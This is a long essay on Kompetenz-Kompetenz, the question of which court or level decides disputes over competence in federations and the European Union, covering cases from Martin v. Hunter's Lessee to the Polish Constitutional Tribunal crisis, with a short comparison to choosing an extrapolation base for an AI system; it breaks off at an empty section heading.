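# Who decides which level decides: disputes over competence in federations, the European Union and AI alignment

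## The question of who decides which level decides

Disputes over competence, the legal power to decide a given matter, arise wherever people live under several governments. A level is any of the nested communities or governments that may claim a decision, such as a town, a member state or a union. When two levels claim the same decision, someone has to rule on which of them has the competence, and the losing side may deny that whoever ruled had the power to do so. German jurists call this power Kompetenz-Kompetenz, or competence over competences. Federations have argued about it since the nineteenth century, and the European Union argues about it now. A version of the same problem has appeared in work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to, where the question is whose wishes a system should follow.

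A Danish case about severance pay illustrates such a dispute. Ajos, a private firm, dismissed a long-serving employee and refused him severance pay because a Danish statute denied it to people who could already draw a pension from their employer. His side argued that the statute discriminated against older workers, which EU law forbids. The Danish Supreme Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in 2016 that the principle against age discrimination applied even between a private employer and an employee. It also ruled that a Danish court must not apply the statute if it could not interpret the statute consistently with that principle. Later that year the Danish judges applied the statute anyway. Denmark's constitution lets parliament hand powers to international bodies only "to a specified extent", and in the judges' view the act by which Denmark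 had joined the Union did not cover an unwritten principle that EU judges had developed.

The Danish position is that the national act of assent fixes how far EU law prevails in Denmark, and that the Danish court enforces this limit. Benedikt Riedl, a public lawyer in Munich who works for a former judge of the German constitutional court, finds this position formal but consistent. He complains, however, that nobody can tell when the Danish judges would refuse again, because an earlier judgment had seemed to reserve refusals to apply EU judgments for exceptional circumstances and Ajos attached no such conditions. Riedl lists Germany, France, the Czech Republic and Poland as further countries whose courts have declared EU judgments inapplicable for want of competence. France is an odd inclusion, since by his own account the French courts use a different test that makes a separate review of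 competence redundant.

### Three questions in one dispute

People on both sides of a case like Ajos tend to argue about several questions at once. One is the allocation question of which level ought to decide, in this case whether Denmark or the Union should settle how employers treat older workers. People argue it on grounds of policy and self-government. A common labour market may need common rules, or pension systems may differ too much between countries for one rule to suit them all. A lawyer can believe that the Union ought to decide and still hold that current law gives it no power to do so.

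The umpire question is who rules when the levels disagree about where a competence lies. An umpire may be a person, a court or a procedure, and its ruling is final if no other body may lawfully set it aside. In Ajos, each court took itself to be the umpire. Riedl observes that the EU treaties contain no explicit rule for resolving a conflict between courts over who has the final say on competence. Both sides accept that the Union has limited powers but disagree about who may enforce the limit.

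The amendment question is who may change the allocation. For the EU the answer is fairly settled. The member states may change it by amending the treaties and ratifying the amendment at home. Agreeing on that answer would not have narrowed the dispute between the Danish and EU judges.

The three questions are distinct, but an answer to one can undercut an answer to another. Suppose the EU Court has the last word and reads the treaties more broadly than Denmark did when it joined. Denmark may ask for an amendment to restore the narrower reading, but every other member must consent, and those that like the broad reading will refuse. The Court will then have extended the EU's powers, even though the member states still hold the power to amend the treaties. If instead each national court has the last word for its own country, each of the twenty-seven can narrow the treaties without an amendment.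 That is why disputes over who has the last word are as bitter as disputes over the powers themselves.

Three courts dominate modern disputes over who decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, gives binding interpretations of EU law, often at the request of a national judge during a case, and claims exclusive authority to declare EU acts invalid. The German Federal Constitutional Court, in Karlsruhe, reviews whether the acts of German public bodies comply with the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, and has also claimed the power to review whether EU institutions stay within their powers. The United States Supreme Court hears appeals from the federal courts and, on points of federal law, from state courts, so one court rules on the limits of both federal and state power.

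### Conferral, ultra vires and primacy

The legal terms competence and conferral recur in all of these disputes. Competence is the legal power to act on a matter. For example, the EU, rather than Denmark on its own, has the competence to set customs duties at the EU's outer border. Conferral is the principle that a union has only the powers its members have given it. The EU cannot redraw the boundaries of Danish municipalities, however good its reasons, because no treaty article gives it that power.

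An act is ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers", when it exceeds the competence of the body that issued it. In the Holubec case, the Czech Constitutional Court applied the term to an EU judgment on pensions. The court had earlier promised to intervene only in very exceptional cases. Riedl faults it for failing to explain what made this one exceptional and for declining to refer the matter to the EU Court first. The German court's 2020 ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases is the best-known example of a national court finding an EU act ultra vires.

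Primacy is the rule that union law is applied in place of a member state's conflicting law. An early example is Article 2 of the constitution of the North German Confederation, the *Verfassung des Norddeutschen Bundes* (1867), which gave federal laws precedence over state laws. The same sentence required the Confederation to legislate in accordance with the content of the constitution, so its laws prevailed only if it had the competence to make them.

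Because of this condition, a union that cites primacy to answer a challenge to its competence assumes the point in dispute. The Danish judges could accept that EU law prevails over Danish law wherever Denmark had handed over the power, but deny that it had handed over this one. The two sides also disagree about the source of primacy. The EU Court derives it from the autonomy of the EU legal order, meaning its independence from national constitutions. According to Riedl, no national constitutional court accepts that derivation; they trace the force of EU law to the acts by which their own parliaments assented to it. If the national courts are right, it is natural for them to think that they may also interpret the terms of the grant. This does not strictly follow, since a parliament could assent to a treaty that makes someone else its interpreter, and the two sides dispute whether the parliaments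 did so.

### Two meanings of Kompetenz-Kompetenz

The idea of Kompetenz-Kompetenz is older than the German Federal Constitutional Court, which some encyclopedia entries credit with it. The court began its work in 1951, but Rupert Emerson's *State and Sovereignty in Modern Germany* (1928) already treats Kompetenz-Kompetenz as the central doctrine of German writing on sovereignty after 1871. In that literature the word means a state's power to enlarge its own powers, which is an answer to the amendment question.

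The doctrine grew out of German unification. The German Confederation of 1815 was a league of some forty states, and its constitution described it as an international association. The North German Confederation of 1867 and the German Empire of 1871 bound their members far more closely, and jurists had to explain what had become of the members' sovereignty, or supreme authority. C. E. Merriam's *History of the Theory of Sovereignty Since Rousseau* traces the argument. The prevailing theory came from the historian Georg Waitz, who had drawn on Tocqueville's account of the United States. In 1853 Waitz proposed that sovereignty could be divided by subject, with the centre sovereign in its sphere and each state in its own. The division limited the extent of each one's sovereignty but not its content. The theory had obvious political appeal because both the centre and the states could claim to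 be sovereign, but it left open who would draw the boundary between their spheres.

Georg Meyer argued in 1868 that a true state must be able to act on any subject it chooses, and so must be able to determine its own jurisdiction. Jurists had in mind Article 78 of the North German Confederation's constitution, which governed amendments and allowed the federal legislature to add new subjects to its own competences. The clause was controversial enough that a Berlin publisher brought out a 124-page tract on it, *Die Competenz des Norddeutschen Bundes aus Artikel 78 der Bundesverfassung* (1870).

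Albert Hänel, a jurist and liberal politician whose *Studien zum deutschen Staatsrechte* began to appear in 1873, gave the doctrine its classic form. He argued that a higher body can lawfully widen, narrow or remove a city's powers, and that the same holds for every association and every organ of local government. At some level there is a body whose limits no one else can lawfully set, and that body is the sovereign. Hänel concluded that in Germany it was the Empire, which could increase its own powers and diminish those of the states by entirely constitutional means. He conceded that the Empire exercised only some of the powers of government at any given moment, but his claim concerned the powers it could lawfully take on. Paul Laband, the leading commentator on the imperial constitution, drew the same conclusion more bluntly. He called double sovereignty a chimera and held that whoever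 can fix the limits of jurisdiction is the sovereign.

Georg Jellinek, an Austrian contemporary of Hänel, pointed to a weakness in the scheme using the case of Bulgaria, then under Turkish overlordship. Neither country could change the boundary between their powers by its own will, so neither was sovereign by Hänel's test. Jellinek therefore preferred to define the sovereign as a state that can be legally bound only by its own will. Emerson judges the two definitions nearly equivalent, and they may be for a unitary state, but the counterexample has stayed useful longer than the definition. In today's EU, too, neither the central institutions nor any single member can change the boundary alone, so Kompetenz-Kompetenz need not sit at one level or the other.

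Max von Seydel, a Bavarian, objected on behalf of the states. He agreed with Laband that sovereignty cannot be divided, but concluded that the member states had kept all of it. He regarded the imperial constitution as a treaty among sovereigns, and the amendment clause as a convenience to stop one obstinate state from blocking the rest. He admitted that amendments could in principle destroy the states' sovereignty, but replied that nobody had intended the clause for that. Emerson reports that Seydel's attack on Waitz prevailed, while his own theory of federalism won no followers. Both camps reasoned from the premise that sovereignty is indivisible, which implies that there is one holder but does not establish which.

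Kompetenz-Kompetenz also means a court's or tribunal's power to rule on its own jurisdiction, which bears on the umpire question. Arbitrators rely on this power constantly, because without it a party could halt a case simply by denying that the tribunal had jurisdiction. The Hague Convention of 1907 on the peaceful settlement of disputes already recognised it, so this meaning, like the first, is older than the court in Karlsruhe.

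A legislature that may enlarge its own competence can openly change the limits of its power. A court that rules on its own jurisdiction claims only to identify limits that others set, and another court may be entitled to review its ruling. The German court used both ideas in its Lisbon judgment of 2009. It held that the Basic Law forbids Germany to give the EU the power to enlarge its own competences, and it kept for itself a final review of whether the EU stays within the competences it has. The court's use of both ideas is probably why it came to be mistaken for the inventor.

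### The same question about an AI system

Extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more as they wished to be. A patient might demand a drug that would harm her, but refuse it if she had read the trials. Her extrapolated volition is not to take it. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on humanity's extrapolated volition rather than on anyone's literal commands. Any such proposal needs an extrapolation base, the set of people whose extrapolated volition the system would follow.

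Suppose that such a system must decide whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. If the base is the town in the valley, the answer may well be no. If it is the nation, whose cities need the water, the answer may be yes. If it is all of humanity, the system may give weight to a rare species that neither the town nor the nation cares much about. The choice of base would matter little if these disagreements vanished once everyone knew enough and had thought for long enough, but no one has shown that they would, and a conflict of interests can survive full information. If they persist, someone must choose the base. Leaving the choice to the idealized people does not solve the problem, because the designer has to know which people to idealize before asking them, and each group may name itself. In Ajos, too, each court's answer depended on the legal order from which it started. The AI case is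 harder in one respect, because the judges in Ajos had treaties and a constitution to interpret, whereas no agreed text yet allots decisions among possible bases.

Democratic theorists call the general form of this difficulty the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan gave the problem its standard statement in 1983, arguing that democratic procedure cannot by itself determine who may vote, because a vote on that question already needs a defined electorate. In 2007 Robert Goodin considered the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. He pointed out that who is affected depends on what is decided, which in turn depends on who takes part and what they put on the agenda. To escape this circle, he argued, the principle must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to including everyone in the world. Few existing electorates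 could pass this test, and a town deciding about its own valley is one example that would fail it.

Lawyers and political theorists have defended five main answers to the question of who decides which level decides. The first gives the last word to the union's common court, so that the law means the same thing everywhere. The second gives it to the member states, on the ground that those who granted the powers should judge how far the grant extends. The third leaves the decision to elected institutions, with judges largely staying out of it. The fourth creates a mixed body with members drawn from both levels. The fifth gives no one the last word and lets both levels continue to claim it, in the hope that each will use its claim with restraint.

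## The common court has the last word

The simplest argument for giving the last word to a union's own court is that a shared law needs a single interpreter. If the courts of each of the twenty-seven member states could decide the limits of the EU's powers, a customs rule might bind an importer in Hamburg but not one in Gdańsk. A national court that sets those limits also decides how much its own state owes the others, so it is judging its own state's case. And a state that exempts itself from a rule usually still benefits when the others obey it. If a national court ruled that the EU had no power to restrict subsidies, that country could subsidise its steelmakers while its neighbours remained bound by the restrictions.

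A body drawn from both levels could also supply a single interpretation, so the need for uniformity does not by itself justify giving the last word to the union's court. The argument that no party should judge its own case is more awkward, because it also counts against the union's court, which belongs to one of the two parties. Judges in the United States faced both problems within a generation of the Constitution.

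### Martin, McCulloch and Cohens

In 1813 the US Supreme Court held that a treaty with Britain protected a British heir's title to land that Virginia had granted to someone else. Virginia's highest court refused to carry out the ruling, denying that Congress could subject its judgments to appeal in a federal court. One of its judges, William Cabell, wrote that the framers must have foreseen disputes over the boundary between state and federal jurisdiction but had provided no umpire.

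Justice Joseph Story answered in *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816) that the people of the United States, rather than the states, had made the Constitution and were free to take powers away from the states. He read the Constitution as extending federal judicial power to cases arising under federal law and treaties, whichever court heard them first. State judges would hear some of these cases, so the Supreme Court had to be able to hear appeals from state courts. Story added that equally learned and honest judges in different states would read the same statute differently, so federal law would vary from state to state without a court above them. He answered the complaint that the Supreme Court might abuse this power by saying that the final decision must rest somewhere and that any holder might abuse it, which is true but would equally support leaving the final decision to Virginia's judges.

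*McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) concerned Maryland's tax on the Baltimore branch of the Bank of the United States. Maryland's lawyers argued that the Constitution gave Congress no power to create a bank. Chief Justice John Marshall found that power in the clause that lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its listed powers, and he held that Maryland could not tax the bank. He wrote that only the Supreme Court could settle such a dispute peacefully.

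Marshall's best argument was about representation. The people of every state elect members of Congress, so they have some control over federal laws that burden them. When Maryland's legislature taxed a federal bank, it burdened people in other states who could not vote its members out. Marshall also promised that the Court would strike down any federal law that used a listed power as a pretext for some other purpose. Later disputes over the commerce power depended largely on how seriously judges took that promise.

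Two years later Marshall extended the Court's reach to state criminal judgments. Virginia had fined the brothers Philip and Mendes Cohen $100 for selling tickets in a lottery that Congress had authorised for the city of Washington. In *Cohens v. Virginia* (1821) the state denied that any federal court could review the conviction, but Marshall held that the Supreme Court could. He repeated Alexander Hamilton's comparison of thirteen independent courts with final jurisdiction over the same laws to a hydra, and noted that there were by then more than twenty. He added that in many states the judges depended on the legislature for their office and salary, so they might be unable to restrain a state that meant to resist federal law. Marshall then upheld the fine, because he read the act of Congress as giving no right to sell tickets where state law forbade it.

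### Costa and Foto-Frost

The Treaty of Rome, by which six states founded the European Economic Community in 1957, had no clause like the American one that makes federal law supreme. The EU Court inferred such a rule in *Costa v. ENEL* (1964). Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer with shares in a power company that Italy had nationalised, refused to pay an electricity bill and claimed that the nationalisation broke the treaty. Italy's Constitutional Court had recently held that a later Italian statute prevailed over the Italian act ratifying the treaty.

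The EU Court reasoned that the member states had permanently limited their sovereign rights and created their own legal order. If later national statutes could override Community law, its force would vary from state to state, which would endanger the treaty's aims and produce the discrimination by nationality that the treaty forbade. The Court also pointed out that the treaty let states depart from its rules only in specified cases, often with prior permission, and that these provisions would be pointless if a state could get the same result by passing a statute.

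*Costa* established which law prevails in a conflict but left open who decides whether a Community act is valid. The Court took up that question in *Foto-Frost* (1987). A German firm had imported East German binoculars through other member states. The European Commission, the Community's executive, decided that German customs must collect duty they had not charged at the time, and a tax court in Hamburg thought this decision unlawful. The treaty had no rule on whether the Hamburg judges could set the decision aside themselves.

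The EU Court held that national courts may uphold a Community act but may not declare one invalid, because conflicting rulings on validity would threaten the unity of the legal order. The treaty already gave the EU Court exclusive power to annul Community acts that were challenged directly, so consistency required the same rule for challenges that arose in national cases. The Court added that it was better placed to judge, because the Community's institutions could appear before it to defend their acts. It then declared the Commission's decision invalid, and the importer won. As in *Cohens*, the common court claimed the power to decide, and the party with most reason to contest that claim got the outcome it wanted.

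### The Polish Tribunal's rulings of 2021

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, whose fifteen judges rule on whether laws comply with the constitution, later challenged these doctrines most openly. Its membership had been in dispute since 2015. The political scientist Aleks Szczerbiak traces the quarrel in Notes from Poland's *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?* (2026). In its final weeks in power, the coalition led by the liberal Civic Platform hurriedly elected five judges. The right-wing Law and Justice party then won a majority, refused to recognise any of them and elected five of its own, whom President Andrzej Duda swore in. The Tribunal, where judges from before 2015 still held a majority, ruled that three of the earlier appointments were lawful, so only two of the new ones could stand. The government did not accept the ruling, so three people sat in seats that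 parliament had already filled. Law and Justice filled further seats as they fell vacant.

The party also remade much of the rest of the judiciary, which brought Poland into conflict with the EU Court. In April 2020 the Court issued an interim order requiring Poland to suspend a new Supreme Court chamber's powers to discipline judges until the final judgment. In March 2021 it held that national courts could review whether the procedures for appointing judges were lawful.

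The Tribunal answered with two rulings. On 14 July 2021 it found that the interim measures on the organisation of Polish courts violated the principle of conferral and Poland's constitutional identity (Wahl, 2026, *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*). It went further on 7 October, in a case brought by the prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, and declared parts of the EU treaties unconstitutional as the EU Court interpreted them, including the provision that obliges members to ensure effective judicial protection. Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around* explains that, in practice, the Tribunal barred Polish judges from examining judicial appointments under EU law. The EU Court required them to look into a colleague's appointment if they doubted that it was lawful, so they now had conflicting instructions.

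Polskie Radio reports that the EU later imposed daily financial penalties on Poland. These were part of the wider dispute over judicial independence. The Commission pursued the Tribunal's two rulings separately, starting a procedure in December 2021 and bringing the case to the EU Court in July 2023. Donald Tusk's government, which took office in December 2023, withdrew Poland's defence and accepted the Commission's complaints. The Court proceeded anyway because it held that only it could determine whether a breach had occurred.

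### Commission v Poland

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for the Commission on every point on 18 December 2025, and its judgment contains two findings that are easy to confuse. The first, according to the Court's press release, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025), is that national courts cannot determine the limits of the Union's powers on their own. The Court accepted the principle of conferral but reasoned that deciding how far the conferred powers reach means interpreting the treaties, which leave binding interpretation to the EU Courts alone. A national court with doubts, even about the Court's own interpretations, may raise them only by referring a question to the Court. The Court also held that Poland could not rely on its constitutional identity to escape the rule of law, a value it had accepted when it joined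 the Union.

The Court also held that the Tribunal itself was not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, because the three appointments of December 2015 and the choice of Julia Przyłębska as president a year later broke fundamental Polish rules. The meeting to nominate candidates for president took place on the day it was called, with one of the fifteen judges absent. Eight of the fourteen present refused to vote because they wanted to wait for the absent judge, yet the names went forward without majority support. The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces a separate treaty, had objected to the 2015 appointments in *Xero Flor v. Poland* in 2021.

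Jakub Jaraczewski and Laurent Pech, in Verfassungsblog's *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law* (2026), welcome the result but accuse the Court of a category error. They argue that if the Tribunal was no longer a court, it could not issue proper judgments, so the Court did not need to treat its rulings as a serious claim about primacy. They suspect that about two-thirds of the judgment was implicitly aimed at genuine constitutional courts, especially Germany's, which had found EU acts ultra vires in 2020. They may be right, but they also note that the judgment follows the order of the Commission's complaints.

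In Verfassungsblog's *The CJEU Versus the Constitutional Tribunal in Poland* (2025), Wojciech Sadurski calls the part of the Court's judgment on primacy "academic", because the Polish government had already conceded the point and nobody took the Tribunal seriously. He thinks only the finding about the Tribunal's composition had practical consequences, but the Court did not say whether Polish judges should treat the Tribunal's existing rulings as void.

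### Poland since the judgment

Tusk's government had ignored the Tribunal's rulings since taking office and left vacant seats unfilled. It changed course in March 2026, and parliament elected six judges. President Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice had backed, accepted the oaths of two and said he was still examining whether parliament had elected the others properly. Anews' *Poland heads for constitutional crisis as gov't bypasses president on judge swearing-in* (2026) reports that ministers regarded the president's role as ceremonial, with no power to choose among the judges. His office replied that anyone who swore the oath in front of the speaker of parliament would be renouncing the post.

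The four took their oaths in parliament in April anyway. Bogdan Święczkowski, a former prosecutor aligned with the opposition who had succeeded Przyłębska as the Tribunal's president, refused to let them hear cases. In July Nawrocki accepted the oath of another judge elected by parliament, Sławomir Patyra, as Do Rzeczy's *Karol Nawrocki przyjął ślubowanie od kolejnego sędziego TK* (2026) reports. But he turned away Maciej Berek, a former minister under Tusk, saying that Berek did not meet the formal requirements. Berek also took his oath in parliament. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, sided largely with the government. UA.News' *Maciej Berek takes oath in Sejm without Karol Nawrocki* reports the commission's view that the president must urgently accept the oaths of judges whom parliament elects, and that if he refuses, they can swear without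 him, provided that they address the oath to him and have it delivered.

On 30 October one of the four, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, ordered Święczkowski to stop work for a month, and her colleagues announced that she now ran the Tribunal. Notes from Poland's *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court* (2026) reports that police surrounded the building and kept Święczkowski out after his supporters had cut through the fence with a power tool. He called it a coup d'état, while the governing coalition said that it was restoring the rule of law. Nawrocki, who was flying to Senegal, had his plane turned round.

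The new judges have since consolidated their control. In mid-November they lifted Święczkowski's immunity from prosecution, partly because he had kept them from hearing cases. Fronda's *Korwin-Piotrowska zwołuje posiedzenie ws. immunitetu prezesa*, which is hostile to them, objects that the law requires ten judges for such a vote and that they first lowered the number to eight. On 26 November a disciplinary panel of the Tribunal suspended him for twelve months, again citing his exclusion of elected judges. RMF24's *Jest decyzja ws. Święczkowskiego. Sąd dyscyplinarny TK poinformował* names the panel's three members, two of whom he had excluded. He had also excluded Berek, who rejected the request that the panel step aside.

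By early December the new leadership was trying to run the court normally. Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026) reports that eight judges voted on 4 December to assign the backlog of cases among the judges alphabetically. TVN24's *Anna Korwin-Piotrowska zwołała kolejne zgromadzenie sędziów TK. Chodzi o immunitet Bogdana Święczkowskiego* reports that Korwin-Piotrowska had called another session on Święczkowski's immunity for 17 December. He continued to call her leadership a usurpation.

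The EU Court's last word on EU law has therefore not settled which judges may sit in Warsaw. The judgment strengthened the government's position but left open whether a judge needs the president's cooperation to take office. If the Commission decided that Poland had failed to comply, it could ask the Court to impose a fine, but this would punish a government that wants to comply for obstruction by a president it does not control. Jaraczewski and Pech add that the Commission had already given up its main leverage by releasing frozen EU funds in return for promises.

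### The union as judge of its own powers

Polish critics of the judgment object mainly to its finding on the limits of EU power. Beata Szydło, a former Law and Justice prime minister, called it usurpation and said, "A few EU judges cannot place themselves above the Polish constitutional system" (translated by Notes from Poland, 2025). A Polish lawyer argues more precisely, in Brussels Signal's *Top Polish lawyer warns EU court seizes power over Constitutional Tribunal* (2025), that the Court gave itself the "power to determine the limits of its own authority", which no treaty provides. The European Conservative's *The Founding Lie of EU Centralisation* calls this Kompetenz-Kompetenz and warns that it opens the way to almost unlimited interference in national law.

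The Court claimed Kompetenz-Kompetenz only in its judicial sense, but the members would find it hard to undo a broad reading of the treaties by amending them. The critics argue less convincingly that the treaties offer no support for the Court's claim, since the members have promised to settle disputes about the treaties only by the methods the treaties provide. It is less clear whether that promise covers a dispute between the Union's court and a national court, and, as Riedl observes, the treaties contain no explicit rule for such a conflict.

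Americans had the same argument two centuries earlier. Spencer Roane, one of the Virginia judges whom Story had overruled, wrote in 1819 that the Supreme Court could judge impartially between two states but not between the United States and one of its members. James Madison had conceded in *The Federalist* in 1788 that the tribunal deciding such disputes would belong to the general government, but he thought some such tribunal essential to prevent an appeal to the sword. Roane's distinction is a good one. A common court has no obvious stake in a quarrel between Poland and Germany over fishing rights, but every ruling on the Union's powers may also enlarge or shrink its own. Whether such courts actually favour the centre is an empirical question. Academic supporters of the Polish judgment have seen the difficulty too. Ezio Perillo agreed with Sadurski in a comment on his article, but asked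 who checks the courts when they judge one another's legitimacy.

Dean Spielmann, the Advocate General who advised the Court in the Polish case, replied that nobody had forced Poland to join and that, having joined, it must respect the "rules of the game". This argument works well against a state that wants to abandon judicial independence altogether, but it is less useful when both sides accept the rules and disagree about what they mean.

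The better reply is the preliminary reference, in which a national court pauses a case and asks the EU Court a question. A constitutional court can use it to explain in full why it thinks the Union has overstepped, and the EU Court must answer. The Polish Tribunal never used it this way. A reference can succeed. In *Foto-Frost*, the Hamburg judges referred their doubts about a Commission decision to the EU Court, which struck the decision down.

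The procedure is less reassuring when the complaint concerns the EU Court's own case law, because the court then hears a complaint against itself. The Danish judges in Ajos referred their question but refused to follow the answer. Under the 2025 judgment, they would have had to comply or ask again.

The capture of the Polish Tribunal strengthens the case for a common court in one respect. If every national court has the right to set the limits of EU power, so does a court that a government has packed, and the other members need some way to refuse its rulings. A single government would find it much harder to pack the court in Luxembourg, where each member state supplies one judge and all the governments must agree to each appointment.

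The Polish facts prove little about independent national courts. The Court's reasoning on the limits of EU power did not depend on who the Tribunal's judges were, so it would have applied equally to a Tribunal with impeccable judges. Nobody accuses the Danish or German constitutional judges of taking seats that belonged to others, and the misconduct in Poland does not show that they read the principle of conferral wrongly. If the Court had begun with the Tribunal's status, as Jaraczewski and Pech recommend, it could have left the claims of independent courts for a case that involved one.

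## The member states have the last word

The case for the member states starts from conferral, the principle that the EU has only the powers its members gave it. On that principle, the EU is roughly the members' agent. Suppose an estate agent hired to sell a house also sells the furniture. If the agent's own reading of the contract were final, the contract's limits would not protect the client. The client's reading could also be wrong, but where neither side's court is neutral, supporters of the member states would rather trust the side that gave the powers than the side that received them.

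A further argument, made in *National Limits, European Claims* (Riedl 2025), is that citizens give the Union its authority through the national parliaments they elect, which pass acts of assent. German lawyers call the content of such an act the integration programme. A Union measure within the programme has the voters' authority even if most of them dislike it, because their national representatives agreed to that kind of measure. Those representatives did not agree to measures outside it. Riedl counts the European Parliament as a second source of legitimacy but does not think it sufficient by itself, partly because votes for it carry unequal weight.

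Riedl also argues that the members could not have let the EU Court decide the limits of its own jurisdiction even if they had wanted to, because many of their constitutions put a core of powers beyond any parliament's reach. The argument explains why a German judge might feel bound to refuse an EU ruling. It is less persuasive to the other members, because under the general law of treaties a state ordinarily cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty.

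The agency argument has a gap, because the members granted the powers jointly. If granting a power brings a right to interpret the grant, that right may belong to all of them together rather than to each one alone. Americans argued over this for three decades.

### Calhoun's veto and Madison's reply

In 1798 Congress made it a crime to publish false and malicious writings against the federal government. Opponents expected little help from the federal judges, all appointed by Presidents Washington and Adams. James Madison and Thomas Jefferson secretly drafted protests for the legislatures of Virginia and Kentucky, which adopted them that winter. Both legislatures described the Constitution as a compact among the states. Kentucky's added that the federal government could not be the final judge of its own powers, because its discretion would then determine them instead of the Constitution. It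 also claimed that each state had an equal right to judge breaches of the compact and choose the remedy. Virginia's declared that the states must "interpose" when the federal government made "deliberate, palpable, and dangerous" use of powers they had not granted. In 1799 Kentucky named nullification as the remedy.

Several northern legislatures replied that such judgments belonged to the federal courts. Neither Virginia nor Kentucky tried to stop enforcement of the law, which expired in 1801, so nobody had to say what would happen if one state declared a law void and the others disagreed.

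In 1828 John C. Calhoun, then vice president, anonymously drafted a protest for South Carolina against a tariff that protected northern manufacturers and raised prices in the cotton states. Over the next few years he developed a scheme for states to challenge federal laws. A state would call a convention, the kind of body that had ratified the Constitution. If the convention found a federal law unconstitutional, the law would be suspended within that state. Congress could then give way or propose a constitutional amendment granting the disputed power. If three quarters of the states ratified the amendment, the objecting state would have to submit or, as Calhoun later allowed in extreme cases, leave the Union. Otherwise, the power would be considered never to have been granted.

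This improved on Kentucky's position because one state could start a dispute but the states together would settle it. Calhoun thought something like this was necessary because a national majority controlled Congress and would eventually control the courts too, through appointments. A region that was always outvoted could expect every doubtful clause to be interpreted against it.

Madison rejected the scheme in a letter of August 1830 to Edward Everett, a Massachusetts congressman, which the *North American Review* printed that autumn. He agreed that the Constitution was a compact, but said that the people of the states had made it together, so no state could alter or annul it alone. Eighteen of the twenty-four states would have to confirm a contested power, so seven could defeat it. Madison objected that this would let the seven impose their reading on the other seventeen, which were equally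 parties to the compact. He granted that the seven might sometimes be right, but said that a permanent rule in their favour would overturn free government.

Madison pointed to other remedies, including elections, impeachment and amendment. If all failed and oppression became intolerable, he thought a people could exercise their natural right to resist, which he placed outside the Constitution. He also insisted that Virginia, in its protest, had written "the states" in the plural and meant joint action. That is a fair reading of Virginia's text but not of Kentucky's, and Jefferson's draft had claimed that each state had a right to nullify.

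Madison's argument about the numbers is hard to answer. An amendment needs three quarters of the states because it changes the bargain, but Calhoun demanded the same majority for Congress to keep a power it might already have. Calhoun's worry about permanent minorities was still serious, since elections offer little protection to a group that always loses them. But he admitted privately in 1830 that the tariff was only the occasion for the quarrel and that its real cause was the southern states' "peculiar" institution of slavery. This complicates his case, because a state's veto would have protected slaveholders from Congress and left the people they enslaved with no protection from the state.

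### The German test, from Maastricht to OMT

In the German version, the power of refusal belongs to the Federal Constitutional Court, which can use it only in a case before it and must give legal reasons. The court claimed the power in broad terms in 1993 and has since attached conditions to it.

The claim came in the Maastricht judgment of October 1993, on the treaty that created the European Union. Several citizens complained that the treaty would empty their right to elect the German parliament, the Bundestag, of substance by moving its powers elsewhere. The court let the treaty stand but accepted the principle behind the complaint, giving every voter a right to enforce it. It held that EU acts outside the powers Germany had granted would not bind anyone in Germany, and that it would check for such acts itself. It also warned EU institutions not to extend the treaty through interpretation.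 The judgment did not require the court to consult the EU Court first or say how serious a breach of those limits had to be.

In its Lisbon judgment of June 2009, the German Constitutional Court kept the power to declare EU acts ultra vires, but confined it to obvious excesses for which complainants could get no remedy at EU level. It also reserved the power to itself, so no other German court, such as a tax court in Hamburg, could use it on its own authority.

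The *Honeywell* decision of July 2010 set the conditions for ultra vires review that still apply. German law had let employers put workers aged 52 or over on fixed-term contracts without giving a reason. In *Mangold* (2005) the EU Court found this incompatible with an unwritten general principle against age discrimination, which Danish judges later refused to apply in *Ajos*. A German labour court followed *Mangold* and held that a worker's fixed-term contract with a car-parts firm had no valid end date. The firm asked the constitutional court to declare *Mangold* ultra vires.

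The court refused. It held that the EU Court must first have a chance to rule on the disputed act through a preliminary reference. The excess must then be manifest and structurally significant, meaning that it shifts power appreciably from the members to the Union. The court added that the EU Court should be allowed some errors. *Mangold* might be poorly reasoned, but an EU directive already banned age discrimination at work, so the ruling had not opened a new field to the Union. Judge Herbert Landau dissented, arguing that the majority had made the test too hard to meet. Humanistische Union's *Ein Urteil, das viel Wirbel hervorgerufen hat* describes the standard after Honeywell as objective arbitrariness, a technical term not meant to insult the judges in Luxembourg.

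The court followed the whole procedure for the first time in a case about Outright Monetary Transactions. Under this programme, announced in 2012, the European Central Bank (ECB) offered to buy the government bonds of euro states in difficulty, though it never bought any. In January 2014 the German judges made their first reference to the EU Court, explaining why they thought the programme was economic policy, which the ECB has no power to make. The EU Court upheld the programme in 2015, subject to limits on how the ECB could buy bonds. In June 2016 the German court said that it had serious objections to the EU Court's reasoning but accepted the result, and it allowed the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to take part only within those limits.

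OMT also clarified the two adjectives in the test. An excess is structurally significant if, for example, it would have needed a treaty amendment. It can be manifest even if lawyers disagree about it. The second point is needed because the EU Court has usually considered the matter and found no excess by the time the test applies. But it also makes "manifest" a weaker limit than it sounds, since an error can be manifest even after the most specialised court in the field has denied it. Much then depends on how willing the German judges are to disagree with that court. In 2020 they applied the same test to another ECB programme and found that the programme failed it.

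Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has since added a requirement that complainants engage with the relevant institutions' case for a measure before it will consider whether the measure is ultra vires. In November 2026 it threw out two cases, one from the right-wing party Alternative for Germany and the other from a group of citizens and firms, against the bonds that the ECB had bought during the pandemic, of which central banks still held about €1.26 trillion. *BVerfG verwirft Verfahren gegen PEPP-Programm der EZB* (Bentzien, 2026) reports that the court found neither had dealt properly with the German government and parliament's arguments for the programme.

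### The Egenberger decision

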